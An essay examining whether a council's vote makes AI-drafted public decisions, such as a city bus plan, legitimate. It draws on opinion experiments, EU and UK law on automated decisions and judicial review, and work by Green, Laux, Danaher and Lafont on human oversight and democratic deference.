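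People's opinion of the humans involved matters in other settings too. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) describes an experiment on traffic policing in which black participants preferred automatic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police employed too few black officers. Residents who think the council has neglected their district for years could likewise welcome an AI's plan and resent any councillor who changed it.

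The possibility of using AI can lower people's opinion of human decisions. In research on public-sector hiring, participants judged how likely they were to face discrimination from an AI or from human recruiters. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said people may start to question human decision-making once they can imagine AI as an alternative. Surveys that use politicians deciding alone as a fixed standard of comparison could therefore become misleading. If a neighbouring city's AI had produced a popular bus plan, residents might be less patient with a plan their own council had written.

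### Who should answer for mistakes

None of these studies appears to have asked people whom they would blame if politicians approved an AI's plan and it failed, so the evidence on blame is only indirect.

Horvath and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept AI for visas and parking permits if applicants could appeal, and less willing if a private company was involved. So people seem to want someone, preferably a public body, who can correct mistakes. An elected council can do this only if it can reopen decisions. A resident who loses a bus stop because of a counting error needs a quick way to get the count checked, rather than having to wait three years for an election.

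Politicians may have a reason to blame the AI when a plan fails. Lünich and colleagues cite earlier research in which human mistakes damaged perceived legitimacy more than an algorithm's mistakes did. If voters react this way to a failed bus plan, a mayor would be better off blaming the AI's forecast than admitting that nobody had checked it. Lünich and colleagues also mention other experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after it made a poor choice, so this excuse might work only a few times.

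In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, warning people that AI decisions are hard to challenge made them less confident that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. City residents could lose some of that confidence if councillors answered every complaint by referring them to the AI system, even when the council has full legal power to change the plan.

### People who lose

Participants in the EU budget and wind turbine experiments lost nothing from the decisions they read about. In a real city, the people who are hard to win over are those who lose something, such as their bus service. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision they opposed "losers' consent". It is harder to get when the loss occurs near where people live. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35 percent accepted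 one within 500 metres of their home.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent with 181 online workers. The employment policy proposals covered the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should favour domestic workers. Participants read that an AI had generated the proposals from interviews with other people in the study. They voted on each proposal and then saw the majority's decision. Every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

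Some participants also used a display that showed where the AI expected each interviewee to stand on a proposal. They could select a person, hear part of the recorded interview and read about the experiences behind that person's view. They had to look at three people with different positions. Participants who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more. They also had more respect for people who disagreed with them, but were not consistently more willing to talk to those people.

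This experiment is closer to ratification than most because people knew that an AI had written the proposals, and a vote decided whether they passed. But the participants voted for themselves instead of through a council, and the decisions had no effect outside the study.

The display might have helped in Boston, where parents who faced a 7:15 start for their children heard little from the teenagers who would have slept longer. Hearing a recording of a tired 16-year-old might have persuaded some parents that the plan had a purpose besides saving money on buses, though they would still have needed child care. The same technique could help a city win support for a bad plan, because whoever selects the recordings can leave out those most damaging to it. A council could reduce this risk by letting opponents choose half of the recordings.

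### Learning that approval is a formality

How much people value politicians' approval presumably depends on what they think the politicians do. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closest to testing this. Participants in their experiment judged the fairness of decisions about where to send police, which students a school should admit and where refugees should live. Some read that an official decided without a machine, and others that an algorithm decided alone. In two mixed versions, the official either treated the algorithm's assessment as additional information or relied on the algorithm more often than not.

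People gave the highest fairness ratings when the official used the algorithm as additional information, and the lowest when the algorithm decided alone. Their ratings differed little between procedures where a human did all the work and those where a machine did most of it. Differences in how accurate people thought the procedures were explained part of the pattern.

An official who usually goes along with the machine therefore loses the advantage of the best combination, but people do not seem to find the procedure much less fair than an ordinary human decision. This is mildly reassuring for a council that approves most of what it receives. But "more often than not" could mean 60 percent of cases, far below the 99.99 percent of statutory instruments that the British Parliament lets through. Participants also learned from the start, in a plain description of the procedure, that the official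 usually followed the machine. Residents who had heard for years that councillors examined every plan, and then discovered that they didn't, would also have reason to be angry about the broken promise.

Other research also suggests that the human's role matters. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an AI as more able, benevolent and honest than an AI alone. Two earlier studies had found no difference in perceived fairness between an AI alone and an AI under human supervision. The human supervised every decision in one study, and only those where the AI's confidence was low in the other. Yurrita and colleagues contrast these results with a study that found some sign of a benefit when the human evaluated the AI's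 output as advice. If people make the same distinction for politicians, a council that only watches for disasters may do little to improve how residents see the AI's decisions.

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which participants learn how often politicians reject an AI's proposals, or learn afterwards that the politicians' approval was a formality. They could easily run one by telling one group that the council rejected none of last year's 100 AI plans, a second group that it rejected 4, and a third that it rejected 30. The rejection rate alone does not show how careful the councillors were, so researchers would also need to tell participants that auditors had planted faulty plans, with half of each group told that the council caught most of them and the other half that it missed most of them.

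The sample would have to be much larger than in the EU budget experiment. If ratings varied as much as they did there, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points. A design that needs fewer people would have the same participants rate a bus plan that the council had approved, then learn that most councillors had voted without opening it, and rate it again. If the ratings hardly changed, either people had never put much faith in the vote, or they didn't mind that councillors hadn't read the plan as long as the buses ran.

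## What the law counts as a human decision

If councillors approved a bus plan without opening it, residents might ask a court to cancel the vote. How closely a judge would examine the approval depends mostly on the type of decision and the type of body that made it. Judges closely examine an official's decision about one person's benefits, and are less strict about a local council's plan for a whole city. They hardly ever ask what members of a national parliament read before passing a law.

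### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank or public body may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it.

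An organisation can't get round Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "approve" on every result, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The human check has to be meaningful, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's human review was adequate in several cases where it had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, and the drivers did not have to prove that the review was inadequate. The court wasn't convinced that it was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or what qualifications they had.

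The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the customer could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

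This makes a human signature less useful as protection against a legal challenge. Suppose a council's licensing committee votes on every taxi licence application and follows an AI's advice in 995 of 1,000 cases. A rejected driver could argue that the AI's score was the real decision, even though elected members voted on it. If the committee had studied every file and agreed with a good system, it would need minutes that showed this, because the acceptance rate alone would count against it.

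Article 22 would not help opponents of the bus plan, though. It protects identifiable people against decisions about them, and closing 12 routes affects thousands of people without being a decision about any one of them.

### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

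These rules should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them so that guidance and technical standards can be ready first. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for a delay until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. It proposed 2 August 2028 for AI covered by safety laws for particular sectors, according to European Outdoor Group (2026). National governments wanted the same dates. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), so the main duties under Article 14 will apparently not apply until December 2027.

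Even then, they may not cover a council that votes on AI proposals. The listed uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). The list would normally include a system that decides who can get housing benefit, but not one that drafts a city's budget or bus timetable. An official checking one family's claim would then have a legal right to training and to a system she can overrule, but the councillors voting on the whole housing budget would not.

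### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For such decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person affected information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and bring in a human on request.

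British organisations may generally automate important decisions as long as they provide these safeguards, which gives them more freedom than organisations in the EU. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, a lack of meaningful human involvement means the safeguards apply, but it doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful.

The law gives little detail on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it lets a minister specify cases that do or do not count. The minister would use a statutory instrument under the affirmative procedure, so MPs could settle the matter after half an hour in committee, without being able to amend the text.

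### What councillors have to find out

A British city council is elected, but in law it is a public body with powers that Parliament has given it. Courts can cancel its decisions, including those about whole bus networks, which data protection law doesn't cover.

Someone who holds a legal power must normally use it themselves. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that if a computer appears to have taken a decision, a court might regard this as unlawful delegation. English judges have applied the same principle to people. In 1970 a company called Lavender challenged a housing minister's refusal to let it dig for gravel. The minister's policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had really made the decision. A council that resolved always to adopt the AI's plan would have the same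 problem, but this rule would not stop a council from approving every plan if it considered each one.

Councillors also have a duty to inform themselves. It comes from a dispute between an elected council and a minister. In 1976 newly elected councillors in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped their predecessors' plan to end selective schooling, and the education secretary ordered them to carry it out. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the minister had to ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

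*AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to AI. A council that can't explain where its key data came from, or how good and relevant the data are, may have trouble defending its decision. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can use the same duty to challenge decisions that leave gaps in official data, such as the cleaner's absence from the city's ticket records.

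The case would be hard to win, because courts let a council decide how much information to gather. They intervene only if no reasonable council could have thought it knew enough. A council that had ticket records, traffic counts and a public consultation would probably meet that standard, even if a better survey would have found the cleaner.

Judges may also normally assume that councillors who followed an official's recommendation relied on the advice in the official's report, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Mansell*, a 2017 planning case. A challenger has to show that the report misled councillors on something that mattered to the decision, and that nobody corrected it before the vote. A serious mistake in an AI-written report could therefore lead a court to overturn the decision. If the report was accurate but councillors never opened it, their decision would probably stand unless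 someone could prove that they hadn't opened it.

But there are exceptions. In 2012 North Somerset Council approved a budget that cut its youth services. Equality law required the councillors to consider the effect on groups such as disabled people, and officials had assessed this effect in writing. The councillors' papers said the assessments were available but didn't include them. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that it could not infer from this that the councillors had read them, so the council had broken its duty. The financial year was over by then, and the court let the budget stand.

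The North Somerset ruling shows that a court can examine what elected members read before a budget vote if the law requires them to consider a particular thing. A city that wanted its councillors to take AI proposals seriously could ask for a similar duty, such as considering the alternatives that the system discarded. The ruling also shows that a late victory achieves little, since drivers affected by a bus plan might have found other jobs by the time a court ruled on it.

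Councillors can also use AI to summarise responses to public consultations. If a council consults residents, it must conscientiously take their responses into account. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, advises that members needn't read every one of thousands of responses, but that an AI summary has to be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. An important point may be made only once. If 3,000 people complain about fares and one engineer points out that a bridge is too weak for the new buses, a summary that ranks points by frequency could leave out the engineer's warning.

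The Tameside duty applies to rejections as well as approvals. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses the Dutch school board experiments and also cites 2003 work in which people used automated systems too little as well as too much. A council that rejected a sound plan without reading it, because a machine had written it, would have failed to inform itself just as much as one that approved a bad plan unread.

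The rules may change. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has chosen automated decisions by public bodies as one of ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer. Its definition covers decisions made "by or for" public bodies using AI, which could include a plan that an AI writes and a council approves.

### Why courts rarely question legislators

National legislatures get much more protection. In the United States, the presiding officers of the two chambers of Congress sign the final text of each bill, known as the enrolled bill, before it goes to the president. In *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that a tariff law was invalid because the signed text left out a section that both chambers had passed. The Supreme Court refused to check the chambers' journals. Under the enrolled-bill rule, the signatures are conclusive proof that Congress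 passed the text.

The rule held even when a mistake was fairly obvious. In 2005 the Senate passed a bill that limited Medicare payments for renting certain medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk wrote 36 months in the copy for the House of Representatives, which passed that version, and the president signed a text that said 13. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2007 without deciding whether the two chambers had passed the same bill. Since American courts won't check whether both chambers voted for the same number, they are very unlikely to check whether members understood where the number came from.

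The main reason is the separation of powers, the principle that the legislature, the government and the courts should not take over one another's work. Voters are supposed to deal with lazy legislators. If judges could cancel a law because members hadn't studied it, they would in effect supervise the legislature, and the losing side in every close vote would have a reason to sue. Judges would also have to work out what hundreds of members had known. Some members read the bill, some ask a colleague who has, and some vote with their party, which they are entitled to do.

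British courts are just as reluctant. In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), a man claimed that the railway board had misled Parliament to obtain an Act that took away his rights to some land. The House of Lords refused to hear evidence on the claim and said it was for Parliament to investigate. By the same reasoning, if a company's AI gave MPs a false forecast and they passed an Act because of it, no court could set the Act aside for that reason.

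Judges are less deferential when a legislature only approves a text that a minister has made. In 2001 the Court of Appeal considered an order that listed Pakistan as a country where there was in general no serious risk of persecution, which made it harder for Pakistanis to appeal when the UK refused them asylum. Although both Houses had approved the order, the court held it unlawful because the minister could not reasonably have reached that view on the evidence about women and religious minorities. The judges reviewed the minister's reasoning without needing to ask what MPs had read. This would be a sensible model for AI proposals, because a court could still overturn a plan approved by elected members if its data or reasoning made no sense.

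### Enough time to read

Some constitutional courts protect legislators' chance to study a bill. On 30 June 2023, Germany's governing parties circulated extensive changes to a bill on heating systems, with the final vote planned for 7 July. Thomas Heilmann, an opposition member of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German parliament, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the vote. On 5 July the court ordered the Bundestag not to hold it that week.

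The court compared the harm on each side. The Bundestag could still pass the law later, while a member who had to vote before he could study the text would permanently lose his right to take part in the debate. The interim order did not decide whether the timetable violated the constitution.

After two more months of reading time, the Bundestag passed the July version of the bill unchanged on 8 September. The order still gave opponents and the public time to find out what the law would do. But a court can only give members time to read a bill, and the Albanian ruling on parliament's rules of procedure had the same limit. Heilmann's case also depended on a member's own rights, so it needed a member willing to sue.

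This kind of protection could become more important as drafting gets faster. An AI could rewrite 100 pages of a bill overnight to suit a new compromise, and the government would be tempted to hold the vote the next morning. A fixed minimum period between the final text and the vote would prevent such a rushed vote without a lawsuit.

German judges have also examined the calculations behind a law. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court ruled on the basic benefit for people without work. The legislature had set the rate for younger children at 60 percent of the adult rate without working out what children need. The court ordered the legislature to produce a transparent and realistic calculation by the end of the year, but didn't choose a different figure itself.

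This approach suits AI proposals fairly well because it relies on reasons that anyone can check rather than on what members were thinking. An AI's stated reasons may not match how it reached a figure, so a court would also need the system's records and an expert who could read them.

### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament's resolution of 12 November 2026, which opposes purely automated political decisions, does not change any of these rules. Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) describes it as non-binding. It is an own-initiative resolution, adopted to state the Parliament's position and not as a step in making a law. It puts political pressure on national governments and on the European Commission, which is normally the only body that can propose EU laws, but a government that ignored the resolution would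 not be breaking the law.

Some of the Parliament's requests would have legal force if others acted on them. It wants to add algorithmic transparency to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to EUbusiness. In practice, every member state would have to agree, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

The Parliament has more control over its own work. The resolution proposes an "AI observatory", a small unit that would help committees evaluate laws on AI and study how AI affects the balance of power between the EU's institutions. The unit is meant to be budget-neutral, so its staff would presumably come from other work. The Parliament also writes its own rules of procedure, which it could use to make members disclose AI-written amendments or to guarantee a minimum reading time. National parliaments would have to make such rules for themselves. The committee in charge of the resolution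 arranged to discuss the draft with some members of national parliaments in April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

### Green's case against relying on a human check

A law that requires a human check is only useful if the human can do it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight, and found that they assumed people could do this. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Green considers this the least demanding approach. Other policies stress that officials should be free to depart from the machine's advice, or require a meaningful human contribution. Washington State, for example, lets public bodies use facial recognition in certain cases, but requires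 "meaningful human review" before any high-impact decision.

Green first objects that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it and tell the public that a human is in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. The Polish job centres came close to this, since counsellors could correct the program's results but had little time to do so.

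The first criticism may be too sweeping, given later evidence that judges and radiologists don't defer blindly to AI. The second can be true even when reviewers are fairly good. If a council catches 60 percent of harmful plans and residents believe it catches nearly all of them, its approval makes the system look safer than it is.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular output, such as a judge's decision on whether to follow a risk score. He explicitly distinguishes this from more democratic ways to govern algorithms, including people's councils, so his survey is not evidence that elected bodies are bad at deciding whether to use an AI. But a council that votes on 1,000 AI plans a year does much the same job as the judge, but as a group.

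He proposes that an agency should first have to justify the algorithm in writing. It would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. If the evidence is missing, the agency should not build the algorithm into its decisions. The agency would then publish its justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it.

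For the bus network, the transport office might run a trial in which councillors review 40 plans, half of them with planted faults. If they missed most of the faults, the city would have to improve the reviews or give up the idea. If they did well, the council would debate the results in public and vote on whether to adopt the system.

Under this arrangement, the council's most important vote is on the AI itself rather than on its proposals. A council can spend weeks on that one decision, which it can't do for each of 1,000 plans. But councillors who find a bus plan hard to judge may find a technical report on an AI no easier, and they could approve the report without reading it, as they might a plan. Suppliers also update their systems often, so the council would need a rule on which changes require a new trial and vote.

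Green's standard could also protect a bad status quo. Human planners make mistakes too, and few cities have had to prove that a councillor's review improves their planners' work. A fair trial would apply the same test to the old procedure.

### Laux's case for building in distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that human overseers are unreliable because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He concludes that institutions should expect overseers to fail and should limit the damage when they do. Democracies already treat officeholders this way. They hold elections every few years and let courts review decisions because they don't assume that people in power will be wise or honest.

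Laux takes six principles from this tradition for the people who oversee AI. These overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently. An official working alone usually meets few of these conditions. An elected council already meets most of them, which is a good argument for giving it the job. The supplier that sets the AI's objective may meet none of them.

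Laux also distinguishes between oversight that is part of making a decision and oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. A council that must vote for a plan before it takes effect is part of making the decision. Approval by silence is much closer to correcting a decision afterwards, so someone has to look for faults before the deadline. The city could rotate that task among members of different parties so that no one gets too used to trusting the system.

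His principles come from democratic theory and are not evidence that overseers who follow them catch more mistakes. Collective decisions could even cause a council to miss more mistakes if each member assumes that a colleague has read the plan. By Green's standard, a city that adopted all six principles would still have to test its council with deliberately faulty plans and count how many it stopped.

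## Whether a final vote is enough for legitimacy in principle

A council that stopped nearly every faulty plan would pass the tests that Green and Laux's work suggests. Some philosophers would still deny that its approval made the plans legitimate, because they think citizens are entitled to more than competent review. Others would call the plans legitimate even if the council reviewed them badly, because an elected body had voted for them.

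### The case that the vote is enough

The simplest defence is that councillors already adopt plans proposed by others. By electing councillors, voters authorise them to decide for the city, and councillors may take advice from anyone. A parking rule is not void because a professor or a neighbouring city thought of it first. An AI's plan has no force until councillors vote for it, and voters can remove those who did at the next election. On this reasoning, the origin of a plan may affect its quality, but not the council's right to adopt it.

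This works well for a single decision but is less convincing when the same adviser writes every proposal. Voters choose a candidate for what she wants for the city, but if she always votes for the AI's proposal, their choice makes no difference. Elections are also a blunt way to hold her to account. A council that votes on 1,000 proposals a year makes 4,000 decisions in a four-year term, and each resident has one ballot to judge them all.

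A separate argument for accepting an AI's proposals is that they may produce better results. If an AI's bus plan would get 2,000 more people to work on time for the same money, a council that vetoes it leaves those people late. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives the example of understaffed tax agencies, where algorithms could find evasion that people miss and so bring in money for public services. He adds that machines might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, though Danaher points out that programmers can build the same biases into the software.

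But an argument from results can also count against the council's vote. Danaher borrows one from the philosopher David Estlund, who presented it in order to reject it. Suppose some decisions are better than others no matter who makes them, and some people are better at finding them. If good results make decisions legitimate, those people should rule. Estlund calls this epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. If an AI takes the place of those people, the argument implies that the council should keep its veto only where the veto does more good than harm. The council might then keep its veto over bridges but lose it over parking rules.

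Danaher thinks both results and procedure count toward legitimacy, because considering only one leads to odd conclusions. Someone who judged only by results might accept cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate, while someone who judged only by procedure might accept a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions. On his mixed view, better bus service counts in favour of an AI's plan but can't make up for every fault in how the city adopted it.

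### Reasons that people cannot follow

In his main argument, Danaher claims that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the algorithms work well and nobody misuses personal data.

Danaher illustrates the problem using Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a frying pan. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm gives them a route. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow, as governments gradually replace systems that people can understand with ones that nobody can.

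Danaher thinks knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough. A resident who hears only that the AI "finds the most efficient network" has no way to argue with its proposal. She must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to it, though she doesn't need to read the code. Danaher gives three reasons why this is hard: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers may not be able to explain, and new algorithms run on top of many older ones.

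He doubts that human review would work as a remedy. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewers can't either. If only specialists can, citizens depend on specialists instead of a machine. A council's vote is a kind of human review, so its members face the same choice between voting on something they can't follow and trusting the few people who can.

The best reply is that people can challenge a plan without understanding the search that found it. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to close 12 of a city's 60 bus routes, and no one could follow a computer's search through them. But a resident can ask why the plan closes route 12 and not route 15, and anyone with the ticket records can work out who would lose in each case. The reply is weaker when the choice rests on a forecast. If the AI keeps route 15 because of a forecast that a new factory district will grow, residents also need to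 know the basis for that forecast.

A second reply is that people already depend on experts they can't follow, such as the engineers who certify bridges. Danaher accepts this but sees it as a compromise to escape if possible, and he worries that large data systems will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI to explain the others, but most people would then depend on whoever built their assistant. He points to chess, where strong players paired with computers could do worse than weaker ones because they second-guessed the machine too often. An assistant that works best when its user defers to it would do little for the user's understanding.

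Danaher concludes that a city using algorithms may get better and even fairer decisions but lose human control and understanding, and that none of the remedies he considers would reliably prevent that loss. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, because he takes their benefits seriously.

### Trusting a proposer without knowing its aims

A council could fully understand a plan and still have no good reason to think its citizens would want it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont discusses this problem in a book on citizens who defer to experts, majorities or randomly selected assemblies. Her argument applies fairly directly to AI, though the book isn't about it.

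In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to what she calls blind deference, but not to delegation. She defines blind deference as deferring to someone with no reason to expect that they will make the decisions one would have made oneself, given the relevant information and time to think. A voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. If she instead picks a candidate who shares her wish for evening bus services, she has some reason to expect that they will agree, even if she knows nothing about bus networks. People can therefore govern themselves without knowing the details.

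This makes "the AI is usually right" the wrong sort of reason to follow it. A person can have excellent grounds for thinking that an adviser makes correct decisions without knowing whether they fit her values. Lafont's example is a citizen who accepts gene editing of human embryos because a majority favours it and majorities tend to be right. She doesn't know whether it is acceptable because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so she can't tell what else she should believe. A councillor who accepts that closing route 12 is correct, without knowing why, has a similar problem. She should look at other little-used routes if the reason is that hardly anyone rides it, but at how far people live from other stops if the reason is that its passengers could walk.

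Lafont also rejects a central part of the authorisation argument. By her account, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge assumes that citizens don't defer blindly if they authorise an agent to decide and can later revoke that authority. Lafont replies that a free choice to defer can still be blind. Otherwise, citizens who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could later change their minds. If she is right, a council's power to switch off its AI doesn't make the decisions made in the meantime democratic.

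When a council approves AI proposals, voters are deferring to councillors, who are deferring to the AI. Voters often have good reason to defer to councillors, since parties publish programmes and councillors have records. But a resident who voted for a party that promised to protect evening buses has no reason to expect that protection if its councillors approve whatever the AI proposes.

The best reply comes from Lafont's own view of experts. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she accepts that experts may make important decisions, such as setting interest rates, if citizens have first settled the goals through public debate. In the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors and economists could explain how scarce hospital beds might become or which industries might fail, but they had no right to decide how much economic risk was worth taking to save lives. An AI that works towards an objective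 the city has publicly debated and adopted would be in roughly the same position as a central bank with a mandate.

Councillors can also gather evidence about whether the AI's aims match their own. If they study 40 of its plans at length and find that they would have chosen much the same plan in 36 cases, they have a reason to expect to agree with the next one. That expectation could be mistaken, but Lafont distinguishes being wrong from being blind.

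Residents who lost the debate over the objective are harder to satisfy, since the AI now works towards a goal they opposed. Lafont holds that the majority owes them a justification that takes their views seriously, even if it thinks those views are mistaken, because it is forcing the result on them. She also holds that self-government requires an effective right to challenge laws in court, though that right is not enough on its own. An AI could write each of these residents a patient, personal explanation, but the majority would meet its obligation only if it was prepared to change its mind when the residents had better arguments.

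### Who sets the AI's objective

Lafont's reply to the problem of experts depends on citizens setting the goals, but a veto doesn't guarantee that they will. Philip Pettit's *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* connects democracy with people's "equally shared control" over their rulers, which he says is why the ancient Greeks saw Athens as a democracy even though it relied on lotteries rather than elections. Pettit is best known for the view that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even someone who treats them kindly. By that standard, people would need control over an AI even if it treated them generously.

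A veto gives a council some control, but little power to direct policy. In the setter model, a proposer can often get far more than the council's median member wants. Control isn't shared equally either. In a city of 200,000 people, everyone has one vote for the council, while the few people who write the AI's objective influence every proposal the council receives.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies and governments hand some decisions about AI to the public. It distinguishes five roles a democratic process can play: informing a decision, specifying its content, making it binding, starting the process, and setting the rules for all of this. A council with only a veto makes decisions binding, but the AI specifies their content, its operators decide when a subject comes up, and whoever designed the arrangement set the rules. At one of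 the levels the paper describes, the positions are reversed, with a democratic process writing the decision and the authority in charge able to veto it.

They don't recommend giving the public every role at once, because a badly informed or unrepresentative process could bind everyone to a poor decision. The same caution applies to a council, whose members may not be ready to write an objective if they have never seen how one affects a bus network.

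Science cannot settle the choice of goal either. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise, and that a single measurable goal leaves out much of what people care about, such as friendship and trust. For example, an old man who takes the bus to the market mainly for the company counts only as one passenger, so a plan that sends him a delivery van instead might score better even though he would lose that company.

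The city could ask another AI to work out what residents want and use that as the objective. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that this misunderstands collective will, which can reasonably be represented in more than one way and is not a single fact that a machine could discover. The result depends partly on the method used. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents live in the centre and 30 in the outskirts. Frequent buses on main roads are supported by everyone in the centre and nobody in the outskirts. An evening bus in every district is supported by half of the centre and 27 of the 30 in the outskirts. The main-road buses have more supporters overall, 70 to 62, but a method that requires support from at least half the residents of each area would choose the evening bus.

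| Objective | Centre (70) | Outskirts (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent buses on main roads | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| An evening bus in every district | 35 | 27 | 62 |

An ordinary poll favours main roads by 70 to 62. Some newer tools look for statements supported by people who otherwise differ, and these would favour the evening bus. Revel and Pénigaud think such results should guide public debate, but they warn against making them binding.

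Companies have experimented with letting the public influence an AI's aims. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI to follow. The company used an edited version of these principles to train a research model, and one of the clauses to train a released model. The public can evidently contribute to an AI's objective, but in this case the company decided how much of their work to use.

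Defenders of the veto can reply that no democracy gives citizens equal control over the agenda, since mayors, party leaders and senior officials all have more than other citizens. A council can also regain much of its control over the agenda while still using the AI, by voting on the objective, demanding proposals on subjects of its choice and letting members submit their own. To vote sensibly on an objective, members would need to see sample plans that follow from it, and they could then revise the objective and ask for new plans. Boston's school committee, by contrast, approved a set of priorities before anyone knew which children would start school at 7:15.

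Even so, the people who turn the objective into measurements would keep some power. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how AI systems shape a decision before anyone makes a choice, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Ji writes mainly about choices that set the course of people's lives, not about legislatures, but a bus plan can have the same fault. If the council asks the AI to serve those who most need buses, and programmers measure need by past journeys, the cleaner who stopped riding when the late bus ended will be counted as having no need.

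### When everyone can blame someone else

The authorisation argument depends on somebody answering for bad decisions. Suppose an AI forecasts that closing a route will affect 300 people, and it actually affects 1,100. The councillors say they relied on the forecast. The supplier says its system only gives advice and the council voted for the plan. The transport office says it carried out the vote. All of these statements may be true, and the passengers still have no one to hold responsible.

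A vote can make this worse by giving the supplier an excuse it wouldn't have if the AI decided alone. Lafont cites the political scientists Landa and Pevnick for the view that it is extremely dangerous to defer to people who have decisive power but no accountability. She is writing about randomly selected assemblies, but the description also fits a supplier whose plans the council always approves.

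Cities can close much of this gap by assigning responsibility in advance. One way is to hold councillors responsible for whatever they approve, as ministers in some countries traditionally answer for their departments' mistakes. This gives councillors a strong reason to check plans. But it is unfair to punish people for faults they could not have found, and councillors who expect such punishment may reject good plans to protect themselves.

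Dividing responsibility more finely might work better. The supplier could pay for errors in data and calculation, the council could answer for the objective and the risks it knew about, and the transport office could answer for departures from the plan. The city would have to record which version of the system wrote each plan, and with what data and instructions, or the parties would argue about those facts.

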